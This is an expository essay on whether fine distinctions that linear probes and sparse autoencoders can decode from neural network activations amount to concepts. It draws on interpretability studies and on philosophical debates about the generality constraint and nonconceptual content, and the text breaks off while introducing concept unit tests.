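# Whether decodable fine-grained distinctions in neural network activations amount to concepts

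## What it means to decode a distinction, and why it is unclear whether that shows a concept

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of arithmetic steps. Engineers adjust the network's internal settings on many examples until the outputs are good, rather than writing the steps by hand. Afterwards, nobody knows in detail what the numbers in the middle stand for, which is what the field of interpretability tries to find out.

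Researchers often find that a network's activations carry finer information than its answers do. A model may give two slightly different pictures the same label even though a simple statistical test on its activations can distinguish them. Philosophers have long argued over a similar gap in human perception, since people can distinguish many more shades of colour than they have names for. In both cases it is unclear whether registering a difference amounts to having a concept of it.

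### Activations and layers

A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one list of numbers at each token's position and updates that list in stages called layers. An activation is the list at one layer and one position.

Researchers call the running list the residual stream. A paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, likens it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. "Writing" here means addition. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of interpretability is

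new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention step mostly brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step does further computation on the numbers at this position. After the last layer, one fixed multiplication turns the list of numbers into a score for every possible next token, and the network's output depends on those scores.

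Each layer adds to the list of numbers rather than replacing it, so what an early layer writes tends to stay there, whether or not a later step uses it, unless a later layer cancels it. Everything the layers write also shares the same numbers. In a small example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a network encodes "dogs" as (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" as (0.6, 1.8), so its activation for "dogs jump" is the sum, (2.6, 1.5). Each word corresponds to a direction in the plane rather than to either number alone, and interpretability researchers call such a direction a concept vector. The name is a convention, and it leaves open whether the direction is a concept in any further sense.

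### The linear probe

To find out whether activations carry some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input while the network itself stays fixed. The simplest kind, the linear probe, has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. For an activation h it computes

w · h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds up the products, and then adds the constant b. It predicts class B if the total is above 0 and class A otherwise. The weights w define a direction, the product w · h measures how far the activation lies along it, and b sets the cut-off.

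Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes of this kind for four topics, one of them ambition. They assembled 11,854 short texts in pairs of similar structure. One text in each pair expressed ambition ("I aim to reach a million followers this year") and the other did not. They ran the texts through several open models, including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and saved the activations from every layer. Training then adjusted w and b in small steps to make the probes' predictions match the labels. The researchers used 70% of the texts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. On the activations before the first layer, which reflect only the last token, the probes did little better than chance, but at every later layer of Llama-3-8B they did much better.

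A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels on a few thousand examples, even labels assigned by coin toss, so a perfect score on the training examples means very little. A distinction counts as decodable only if the probe predicts it on held-out examples, and does so better than suitable controls, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Even then, as Barez and colleagues point out, a successful probe establishes only that the information is present, not that the network depends on it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form too complicated for that probe.

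### Two shades of red

Suppose a network for naming colours has activations of only two numbers. Shade A, a red, gives the activation (2.0, 0.9). Shade B, a very slightly different red, gives (2.0, 1.1). A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −1 ignores the first number and scores the shades as follows:

- Shade A: 0 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.1
- Shade B: 0 × 2.0 + 1 × 1.1 − 1 = +0.1

One score is below zero and the other above, so the probe separates the shades. With real data, it would also matter how much the second number varies between viewings of the same shade. A gap of 0.2 is easily enough if the scatter is 0.01, but not much use if it is 1. If the network ignores the second number and outputs "red" whenever the first exceeds 1, it outputs "red" for both shades. The distinction is then decodable but has no effect on the network's behaviour, which would stay the same even if a researcher changed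 the second number from 0.9 to 1.1 by hand.

The case is harder if the network also has a sorting arm that drops a paint chip into the left tray when the second number is below 1, and into the right tray otherwise. With the naming step unchanged, the network outputs "red" for both chips but puts them in different trays. If a researcher changes the second number from 0.9 to 1.1 while shade A is in view, the chip lands in the right tray, so the network uses the distinction even though it still has no way to name it.

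Language models contain something like the sorting arm. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters are already on a line to break it in the right place. The researchers found where the activations encode that count. When they replaced the encoding with the average encoding of a different count, the model's line-breaking also changed.

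### Five properties of a distinction

The toy network shows that several claims about a distinction, which sound alike in conversation, can come apart. Five of them matter for what follows:

- The distinction is decodable: a probe can predict it from activations, on new examples and better than controls.
- The network uses it: changing its encoding changes what the network does, in the way the distinction predicts.
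- The network reports it on request, for instance by stating a line's length when someone asks.
- The network can apply it to new tasks, beyond whatever routine already depends on it.
- The network recognises it again later, so that after an interval it can tell whether a second chip has the same shade as the first.

The sorting network has only the first two of the five properties. Only the tray step reads the second number, so the network cannot use that number to answer a new question, such as which of three chips is closest to shade B. It also keeps no record of a chip once the chip has gone.

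Some of these properties depend on others. A correct report that comes from the encoded distinction is itself a use of it, but a network can use a distinction without reporting it. Even when a network has several of these properties, they may come from different internal processes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a Claude model was given short passages and asked to continue the text with the same line width, state a character count, or give the first letter of that count as a word. It did all three well. Researchers then edited the part of the activations that disposes the model to produce number words, changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties. In one passage, the stated count went from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line breaks did not move. Showing that a model uses a distinction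 in one task therefore does not show that the same encoding is available for another, so researchers have to test each property separately.

### Three kinds of fineness

In this debate, a "fine-grained" distinction can be a difference between nearby degrees on a scale, between similar narrow categories, or between two particular inputs that differ slightly.

A probe can decode line length well across a wide range yet barely distinguish lines that differ by one character. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe that outputs a number, and it predicted a line's character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The counts in the study ran up to about 150, and over that range a probe can reach this R² while missing by several characters each time. They also fitted a separate probe for each possible count, and these had a typical error of 5 characters. If the errors follow a bell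 curve, a probe of that precision would tell a line of 40 characters from one of 60 nearly every time, but a line of 40 from one of 41 only about 54 times in 100.

Narrow categories include similar species of bird and individual medical diagnoses. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), two models that answer questions about medical images missed nearly every case of pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. But a linear probe on their activations scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. This means that, given one image with the condition and one without, the probe would score the one with the condition higher about three times in four. The probe is far more accurate than the models' answers would suggest, though not accurate enough for a diagnosis.

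The two shades of red are an example of a small difference between particular inputs. *STATUS Bench* (2025) provides a real example by testing whether models that take images can tell apart different states of an object. A common failure is to give both images the same label. According to its analysis, the difference was still present in the layer just before the final step that produces the answer in 73.76% of test cases. In all results of this sort, the difference is between two activations, and neither activation need contain a comparison or anything that marks its own input as a kind of thing.

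The candidate concept differs in each case. For a line of 41 characters, it would combine the familiar concepts of a number, a character and a line. For pneumothorax, there is a single word that specialists know and most people do not. For shade B, there may be no word, and people can only point to it.

### What "concept" means

People who agree on every measurement so far can still disagree about whether a network has a concept, because they mean different things by "concept". Some common ground is the idea that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, which is where Margolis and Laurence (2023) start in *Concepts*. For example, Sue's belief that Dave is taller than Cathy has parts for Dave, Cathy and being taller, and the same parts turn up in her other beliefs.

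The usual view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, which are particular items inside a thinker that have causes and effects. Philosophers in the tradition of Gottlob Frege take concepts to be abstract objects, closer to the meaning of a word than to anything in a head, so there can be concepts that no one will ever acquire. Others identify a concept with an ability rather than with either kind of item. On this view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them.

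The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) treats concepts as abstract constituents of content (what someone believes or perceives to be so) and mastering a concept as a psychological achievement. This usefully separates what a concept is from what it takes to possess one, since most of the argument over neural networks is about possession.

Whether the toy network has a concept depends on what concepts are. If they are mental representations, the network's second number could be one, because it is inside the network and varies with the shade, but someone would still have to show that it works as a part of thoughts. If having a concept is an ability, the first version of the network shows no such ability, because it never responds differently to the two shades; only the probe distinguishes them. The version with the sorting arm does distinguish them,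 but it draws no inferences.

Interpretability researchers mostly use looser definitions. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts, and they acknowledge that the field uses the term inconsistently. In the philosophical debate, Margolis and Laurence resist treating the dispute as purely verbal and letting each side keep its own numbered sense of "concept", because each side ties its definition to a rival account of how minds work. The choice of definition matters for networks too. Anyone who hears that a model has the concept of a 41-character line will expect it to answer questions about such lines, compare them with others and reason about them, but a probe result alone supports none of those expectations.

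Researchers and philosophers have proposed four answers, or the ideas behind them. The most permissive, common in interpretability research, is that a direction is already a concept if a probe can read the distinction from it across contexts. A stricter answer, which draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, is that the network has the concept only if it can combine it freely with its other concepts in new thoughts. This requirement is called the generality constraint. Defenders of nonconceptual content hold that a system can represent a fine difference, correctly or incorrectly, without having the concepts that someone would need to specify it. On a view that goes back to John McDowell, a perceiver can capture even the finest shade with a demonstrative concept, "that shade", which picks out the colour through a sample in view. This view usually requires that the perceiver can recognise the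 same shade again later.

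## The view that a decodable direction is a concept

The permissive usage, which calls any decodable direction a concept, rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, each for one feature of the input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the activation for an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

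Each a is a fixed direction for some property, and the z in front of it measures how strongly the input involves that property. One direction might be for cats, for example. For any one input, nearly all the z's are zero. If the hypothesis is right, a network builds its activations by combining directions from a shared set, and it uses the same direction whenever the corresponding property is present. Concepts are supposed to play much the same role in thoughts, which is a reason to call these directions concepts.

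### How researchers make a concept vector

To make a concept vector, researchers need two sets of texts that differ, as far as possible, in only one property. Abdelwahab and colleagues studied ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They defined ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal or higher status through effort, skill or courage. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write paired texts modelled on short passages from old books. GPT-4o also checked the label of every text, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels differed. They removed pairs with words such as "ambitious" or "aspire", because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting those words.

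The simplest way to get a direction from the saved activations of one layer is to average them for each set of texts and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (2.5, 1.5) for texts with ambition and (1.0, 1.5) for texts without. The difference, (1.5, 0), is the concept vector. The second number is zero because it has the same average in both sets. Writing the texts in matched pairs helps because the features they share cancel in the same way.

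The vector scores a text the same way a probe's weights do. The two averages score 3.75 and 1.5, so a natural cut-off is halfway between them, at about 2.6. A new text with the activation (2.2, 0.4) scores 3.3, above the cut-off, so it counts as showing ambition. A linear probe trained on the same activations often gives a direction that separates the sets better, because training accounts for how the activations scatter around their averages.

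Abdelwahab and colleagues tested their probes on seven models from three families. The table gives the share of held-out texts that the probes classified correctly at layer 15, for one model from each family.

| Model | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89% | 89% | 95% | 90% |

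Guessing would score 50%, and probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than that.

These are good results, but some of the accuracy may come from vocabulary alone. When the researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens before the first layer, where no token yet carries information about its neighbours, a probe on Llama-3-8B still detected the concept of ambition 87% of the time. They respond with a second experiment on stories of 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. The output of a probe on the latest token rose during those two sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the running average missed the change. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a running average would dilute two sentences among thirty others whatever the activations contained.

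The texts without ambition were about unrelated subjects, so a probe trained on them has to separate ambition from those subjects, but not from hope, greed or competitiveness. The direction it finds could just as well represent wanting things in general. Even a correctly labeled direction may mix a part that the model can put into words with a part that it cannot.

### Features that unite many appearances of one thing

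Beckmann and Queloz defend the usage philosophically in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026). They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. At the first level, conceptual understanding, a model connects the many ways a single thing can turn up. At the second, it connects things into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and at the third, it brings many facts under one principle.

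Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when text in many languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model received a picture of the bridge. Treating all these inputs as being about the same thing helps to predict what comes next. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a feature that groups inputs in this way performs a core function of a concept.

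Beckmann and Queloz think researchers also have to check that the feature is most active only when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up, as the Anthropic team did, because a feature that responds to this bridge might be one for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. A sceptic could still reply that any system that compresses text well will contain quantities that happen to correlate with what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz therefore add that the feature must play a causal role in what the model does. When the Anthropic team held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

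Having a concept also requires being able to apply it wrongly, so there must be a difference between correct and incorrect uses. On one philosophical account, an internal state is in error when its function is to represent one thing but something else activates it. States, on this view, acquire functions through a history of selection, as hearts did through evolution. Training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the settings that improve a model's predictions, so a feature could acquire a function through training and then be activated in error.

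This is a strong case that the bridge feature is a concept, but interpretability researchers use the word "concept" much more broadly than the case supports. The ambition probe meets only the first condition. Nobody tested whether it distinguishes ambition from closely related traits, or changed the direction to see what the model would do.

The argument from selection also excludes some fine distinctions that a probe can decode. Beckmann and Queloz hold that a model will never learn a distinction that doesn't help it predict. But activations can contain differences that training never selected for and that simply carry over from the input. The second number in the colour network was one of these, since the network's output ignored it. On their account that number would have no function, so it could be neither right nor wrong about the shade. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku does have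 a function, because the model uses it to break lines in the right place.

### How closely the representations match human concepts

A direction for one property shows little about how that property relates to others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whole systems of concepts in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They gave language models a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and produces the word it describes. The descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. After seeing one example of a description paired with the right word, LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time. With 24 examples, it did so 89.5% of the time.

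The model did more than copy the examples. In one variant, an example paired the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a random letter. The model repeated the wrong label when that was the only example, but gave the correct word more often as the researchers added correct examples for other objects.

Xu and colleagues took the activation at the arrow, just before the model produced its answer, as the representation of the object. For each set of worked examples, they made a table of how similar every object's activation was to every other's. They then compared the tables using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tables put all the pairs of objects in the same order. The correlation with the table from 120 worked examples was 0.80 for one example and 0.97 for 24. With more examples, the relations among the objects therefore became nearly the same whichever examples came first,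 as one would expect of concepts that stay the same from one occasion to the next.

The relations also resembled human ones:

- On a standard list of 999 word pairs, the model's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings. For FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, it was 0.46.
- When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's similarities predicted the choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, no method could do better than about 68%.
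- Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average activation gave the human category for 91% of objects.
- Subtracting the activation for an ant from the one for a whale gave a direction for size, along which the researchers could rank other animals. Over 52 scales of this kind, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

This makes it hard to argue that the activations contain only isolated labels. But as evidence about fine distinctions, the study has two weaknesses. Agreement across more than a million pairs of objects mostly reflects large differences, such as between a cat and a hammer, and could stay high even if similar objects swapped positions. The models also matched people worst where people's judgements depended on colour or texture, the properties for which what people can perceive most exceeds what they have words for. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge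 that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

It is also unclear whether the size scale is one concept or a separate concept for each size a probe can distinguish, since the scale is a single direction but animals can lie anywhere along it. Gurnee and colleagues fitted both a single probe for line length and a separate probe for each possible count, so on the permissive view, whether the model has one concept of line length or about 150 seems to depend on which probe the researcher chooses.

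### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

One way around this is to let a method find the directions without telling it what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has a long list of directions, called its dictionary, and has to rebuild every activation from only a few of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

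f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The first step turns it into a list of strengths f(x), one for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second step multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping the strengths sparse, in many versions by adding a penalty of λ times their sum. Researchers then name each entry after looking at the texts on which it is active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a dictionary of this kind.

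Researchers choose the number of entries before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is a different quantity from the number of features in the network, which nobody knows. The survey therefore follows the practice of calling the entries "latents" until someone has shown that they match the network's features.

When researchers enlarge the dictionary, broad entries often split into narrower ones. In an early example that Leask and colleagues cite, an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three entries for letters, digits and encoded characters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation entry that splits into commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no entry for punctuation in general, even if that is the category the model uses. In a related effect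 called absorption, the broad entry remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. For instance, an entry for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because "short" has its own entry.

The penalty explains much of this. Suppose a network represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that its activation for a blue square is (1, 1). A dictionary with separate entries for blue and square reconstructs this activation by using each entry at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" entry pointing along the diagonal reconstructs it at a strength of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, but a larger dictionary can get a lower penalty with nine, one for each combination. The network still represents colour and shape separately.

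### Whether the dictionary's size decides the number of concepts

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. When they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others mostly duplicated what it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, to see whether those directions had parts. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Although the decomposition accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the directions, it led the researchers to conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that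 the choice of size is subjective.

If every entry were a concept, that layer of GPT-2 Small would contain 768 concepts or 98,304, depending on who had trained the dictionary. Other choices also change the list, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces another way of building dictionaries. With this method, one entry for golden retrievers corresponds to six entries in a dictionary four times larger, for things like fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two standard kinds of sparse autoencoder kept nearly the same retriever entry at both sizes. Some researchers don't use dictionaries at all. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), a concept is whatever a phrase in ordinary language specifies, so the number of concepts is limited only by the phrases someone thinks to try. The method derives a direction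 for each phrase from the model's activations after the model has read it.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces splitting to the training objective. Every labrador is a dog, so an entry for labradors would be active only when an entry for dogs was also active. Dorrell proves that the best possible dictionary never contains such a pair, unless the two directions are identical. It will have separate entries for labradors and for other dogs. None of the roughly 14 million pairs of entries checked in a real dictionary for GPT-2 Small broke this rule. With no limit on the number of entries, splitting can continue until every data point has its own.

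Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that networks lack broad features. By the same reasoning, a narrow entry in a large dictionary is weak evidence that the network has a narrow concept, because the dictionary's training objective would favour such entries even if the network had no such concept.

### The reply from hierarchies and degrees

Defenders of the permissive view can reply that people have concepts of both dogs and labradors, and that nobody expects an exact count of anyone's concepts. They need evidence that the broad and narrow features both belong to the network. Peng and colleagues found some when they trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. The largest dictionaries contained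 both broad and narrow features, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. One entry, for words beginning with "a", got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered at the largest sizes.

This is compatible with Dorrell's proof because the two rest on different training rules. Dorrell's objective penalises the total strength of the active entries, so activating "dog" alongside "labrador" adds to the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only how many entries can be active at once, so a broad entry adds no penalty within that limit. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the same high limit as the largest, the dip for words beginning with "a" disappeared. Much of the splitting may therefore come from limits that are too tight. The result also suggests that a better test than counting entries would be to credit the network only with features that appear in every sufficiently large dictionary.

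The share of features that persists depends on what counts as a match. Peng and colleagues matched two directions if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between them. The six narrow retriever entries in *Beyond SAEs* had similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 with the broad one, so some of them would count as the same feature under that threshold. Peng and colleagues also matched features by the texts on which they were active, a test that is harder for a narrower feature to pass, and 60% and 66% of features persisted in the two models.

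Their theory promises less for fine distinctions. It guarantees that a dictionary with m entries will recover a feature i if

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all the features beyond the m most common. Common features therefore come first. Food and potatoes come up often, but a feature for lines of exactly 41 characters would be active on very few inputs, and the guarantee might not reach it in any dictionary that researchers could afford to train. A hierarchy also suits kinds better than scales. Labradors are a kind of dog, whereas between any two shades of red there is room for another.

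Defenders can account for graded properties by saying that concepts apply in degrees. Beckmann and Queloz allow that for properties such as weight, loudness or redness, the strength of a feature can track how much of the property is present. For individual things and properties that don't come in degrees, they take the strength to reflect how strongly the input suggests that the thing or property is present. The two readings are easy to confuse. If shade B lies slightly further along a "red" direction than shade A, the difference may reflect a redder colour or just better evidence that the colour is red, and a probe that separates the shades will work equally well in either case.

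Even where the strength does track degree, accepting the reply means dropping part of the original claim. On this reply, the two shades are different amounts of red, and 40 and 41 characters are different values of line length. The network would then have concepts of red and line length, but it would not have a further concept of shade B or of a 41-character line merely because a probe can tell them from their neighbours.

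## The view that a concept must be reusable in thought

On a stricter view of concepts, a state counts as a concept only if it can be used outside its original task and combined with others in new thoughts. English speakers, for example, hear a sharp difference between the sounds r and l, and they rely on it to tell "rice" from "lice". But as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, hearing an r does not require any representation of it that could be used in deliberate thinking. On the stricter view, speakers can therefore tell the sounds apart without having a concept of either, though they would have both concepts if decoding and use were enough.

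In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) asks readers to imagine a crab skiing in a graduation gown. Anyone with concepts of crabs, skis and gowns can combine them to imagine this scene, even though nobody has seen it, and start to wonder what the crab is doing with its claws. Shea contrasts this kind of thinking with the mind's special-purpose systems, such as those that control movement, which work well only when their built-in assumptions hold. A network's encoding of a line's length as 41 characters might also belong to a special-purpose system and be useful only for breaking lines.

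### The generality constraint and its readings

Gareth Evans gave the idea its standard form in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, a talk that became a paper in the journal *Mind* a year later, uses a two-way version:

If someone can think that a is F and that b is G, they can also think that a is G and that b is F.

Someone who can think that the first line is 41 characters long and that the title is misspelt must also be able to think that the title is 41 characters long and that the first line is misspelt. They don't have to believe either. Evans himself starts from a single thought, holding that whoever can think that a is F must have the resources to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception.

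The constraint excludes anyone who has learned whole thoughts by rote. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who called a similar property systematicity, described a traveller with a phrase book who might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The colour network with the sorting arm is similarly limited, because it can use its response to shade B in only one way.

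Evans's wording is open to stronger and weaker readings. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, find that it leaves three things to settle:

- What "can" means. A thinker might have the underlying competence for a thought but fail to produce it, through lapses of memory or attention. Clapp and Duhau read Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, as asking for more, namely that a creature be able to have the thought without any particular stimulus to prompt it.
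- What it takes to entertain a thought. It might be enough to recognise that the thought is well formed, or the thinker might have to know what would make it true.
- Which recombinations count. The constraint could require all of them, some of them or only one. Evans himself allowed exceptions for mismatched categories, as in the thought that Caesar is a prime number.

Strict answers to all three questions make the constraint implausible even for people, and loose answers make it trivial. Most of the debate about animals and machines is therefore about which demands to relax.

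In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), Peter Carruthers discusses a bee that navigates by the sun outside the hive and can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive. Inside the dark hive, the bee uses gravity and smell, and can represent the brood chamber as above it. It may have no way to combine these representations and represent nectar as 200 metres north of the brood chamber. If having concepts requires being able to make every such recombination, the bee would then have no concepts. Carruthers prefers a weaker reading that requires only some recombinations, which the bee could meet.

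Clapp and Duhau reply that the bee doesn't fail even the strong reading, because it has two systems of representation, each with its own grammar, and the mixed thought is not well formed in either. But this makes the test too easy to pass. By the same reasoning, the naming arm and the sorting arm of the colour network would be two systems, and neither would be missing anything. Clapp and Duhau themselves make a similar complaint against Fodor and Pylyshyn, that a creature whose inner sentences had no parts would pass any test of rearranging the parts. Researchers testing a network therefore need to decide which recombinations matter before they look at how the network stores information.

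### Beck's argument from rough number

Adults, babies and many animals can see at a glance which of two clouds of dots has more. Psychologists attribute this ability to an approximate number system. They call its states analog magnitudes because some quantity inside the system varies with the number, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. Accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers, a pattern called Weber's law, so 8 and 16 are about as easy to tell apart as 16 and 32.

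Beck argues that these states fail the constraint. His main example was pigeons, but Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, explains the argument with a study of six-month-old babies by Xu and Spelke. Babies who had grown used to pictures of 8 dots looked longer at pictures of 4 or 16, but not reliably at 12. Babies used to 16 dots looked longer at 8 or 32, but not at 12 or 24. They seemed to need a ratio of at least 1:2. The argument then runs:

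1. A baby can represent that 8 is less than 16, and that 12 is less than 24.
2. If these states recombined freely, the baby could also represent that 12 is less than 16.
3. It cannot, because the ratio is too close to 1:1.
4. The states therefore break the generality constraint, so they are not conceptual.

A more precise ability to tell numbers apart would move the limit without removing it. According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, Beck concludes that nonconceptual content extends beyond perception into cognition.

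Clarke rejects the third step, because it assumes that discrimination stops at some ratio. The standard theory of such judgements predicts a gradual decline instead. Suppose each glance gives an estimate that scatters around the true number n in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of w × n. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two numbers is then

P = Φ((n₂ − n₁) / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With w = 0.15, someone who compares 40 dots with 80 will be right more than 99 times in 100. For 40 and 50 the figure is about 85, and for 40 and 41 about 55. It would take several hundred trials to tell this last result from guessing, but at no point does the ability disappear.

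The evidence supports the view that accuracy declines gradually as two numbers get closer in ratio. Clarke reports that Sanford and Halberda ran enough trials to detect that adults perform above chance even when comparing 50 with 51, the hardest ratio they tested. For 398 of their 410 participants, a model in which accuracy declines smoothly predicted the answers better than one in which people eventually give up and guess. Clarke concludes that anyone whose number system can represent both 50 and 51 has the competence to represent that 50 is less than 51, but will often get the comparison wrong.

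Beck has since acknowledged the problem with assuming a cut-off. His argument could work only if "can" means "can reliably", but then ordinary noise would count as the lack of a thought.

### What "about 40" would have to combine with

To satisfy the constraint fully, a representation of "about 40" would have to support more than comparison. It would have to keep its meaning when applied to tones and characters as well as dots. It would also have to combine with representations of other properties, so that the thinker could represent a group as both red and about 40 in number, and enter into other relations, such as being half of about 80 or the total of two groups of about 20. On Camp's reading, it would also have to be available when no group was present to prompt it.

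The human sense of approximate number meets most of the requirements for reuse in thought. Barth and colleagues tested five-year-olds who could not yet count properly. The children saw a group of blue dots, which was then hidden behind a block, and were asked whether it had more dots than a second, red group. They succeeded, and did as well when a series of tones replaced the red dots. They could also add two hidden groups and compare the total with a third. Clarke reviews these experiments and others that found children can use the same system to subtract and multiply. It is less clear whether the states can occur independently of a stimulus, because the children in these experiments had seen the dots moments before.

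Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, answers Beck differently, by asking what such states are about. If "38ish" means a value centred on 38, then 37ish is less than 38ish, and a pigeon that can't tell them apart can't think that. If it means a spread of values, 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish, so a pigeon that treats 38 and 40 alike makes no mistake. Gray favours the second reading, and concludes that pigeons could have "numerical-ish" concepts but probably have no concepts of numbers. Oddly, this reading allows a series of steps from 38ish to 50ish in which no step is an increase, although 50ish is more than 38ish. Ordinary vague words such as "tall" have the same problem, so this is not a decisive objection.

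Under Gray's proposal, a network that tracks line length could have the concept "about 40 characters" without having the concept "exactly 41 characters", because a rough representation may combine with many others even if a precise one combines with none.

A failure to recombine can also be hard to interpret. The philosopher Heck supposes that vision can represent two points as the same colour only if they lie on one small connected surface. Vision would then break the constraint, while belief satisfies it, and Heck infers that the two have different kinds of content. Clapp and Duhau object that vision may use a format in which the missing combinations don't exist. They compare two ways of labelling the same four squares in a two-by-two grid. If the labels are ordered pairs of numbers, swapping the numbers in (1, 2) gives the label of another square. If each label is a letter and a number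 in either order, swapping them still gives a label for the same square.

Duhau already doubted in 2009 that any plausible reading of the constraint separates thought from perception non-trivially. If these objections are right, a state's failure to recombine may show that it is not a component of thought, but not that it represents the world in a special way.

### Lovering and Pavlick's unit tests

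Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), turned a theory of this kind into tests that a network could pass or fail. They started from five conditions that Fodor set out in 1998:

- Concepts are particular items in the mind that act as causes and effects.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are parts of thoughts and of one another, and the whole gets its content from the parts.
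- People learn quite a lot of them.
- Different people can share the same concept.

Lovering and Pavlick combined the condition about the world and the one about sharing into a single test, made two tests from the condition about parts, and made one from the condition about causes. They left out the condition about learning, since few people doubt that networks learn.

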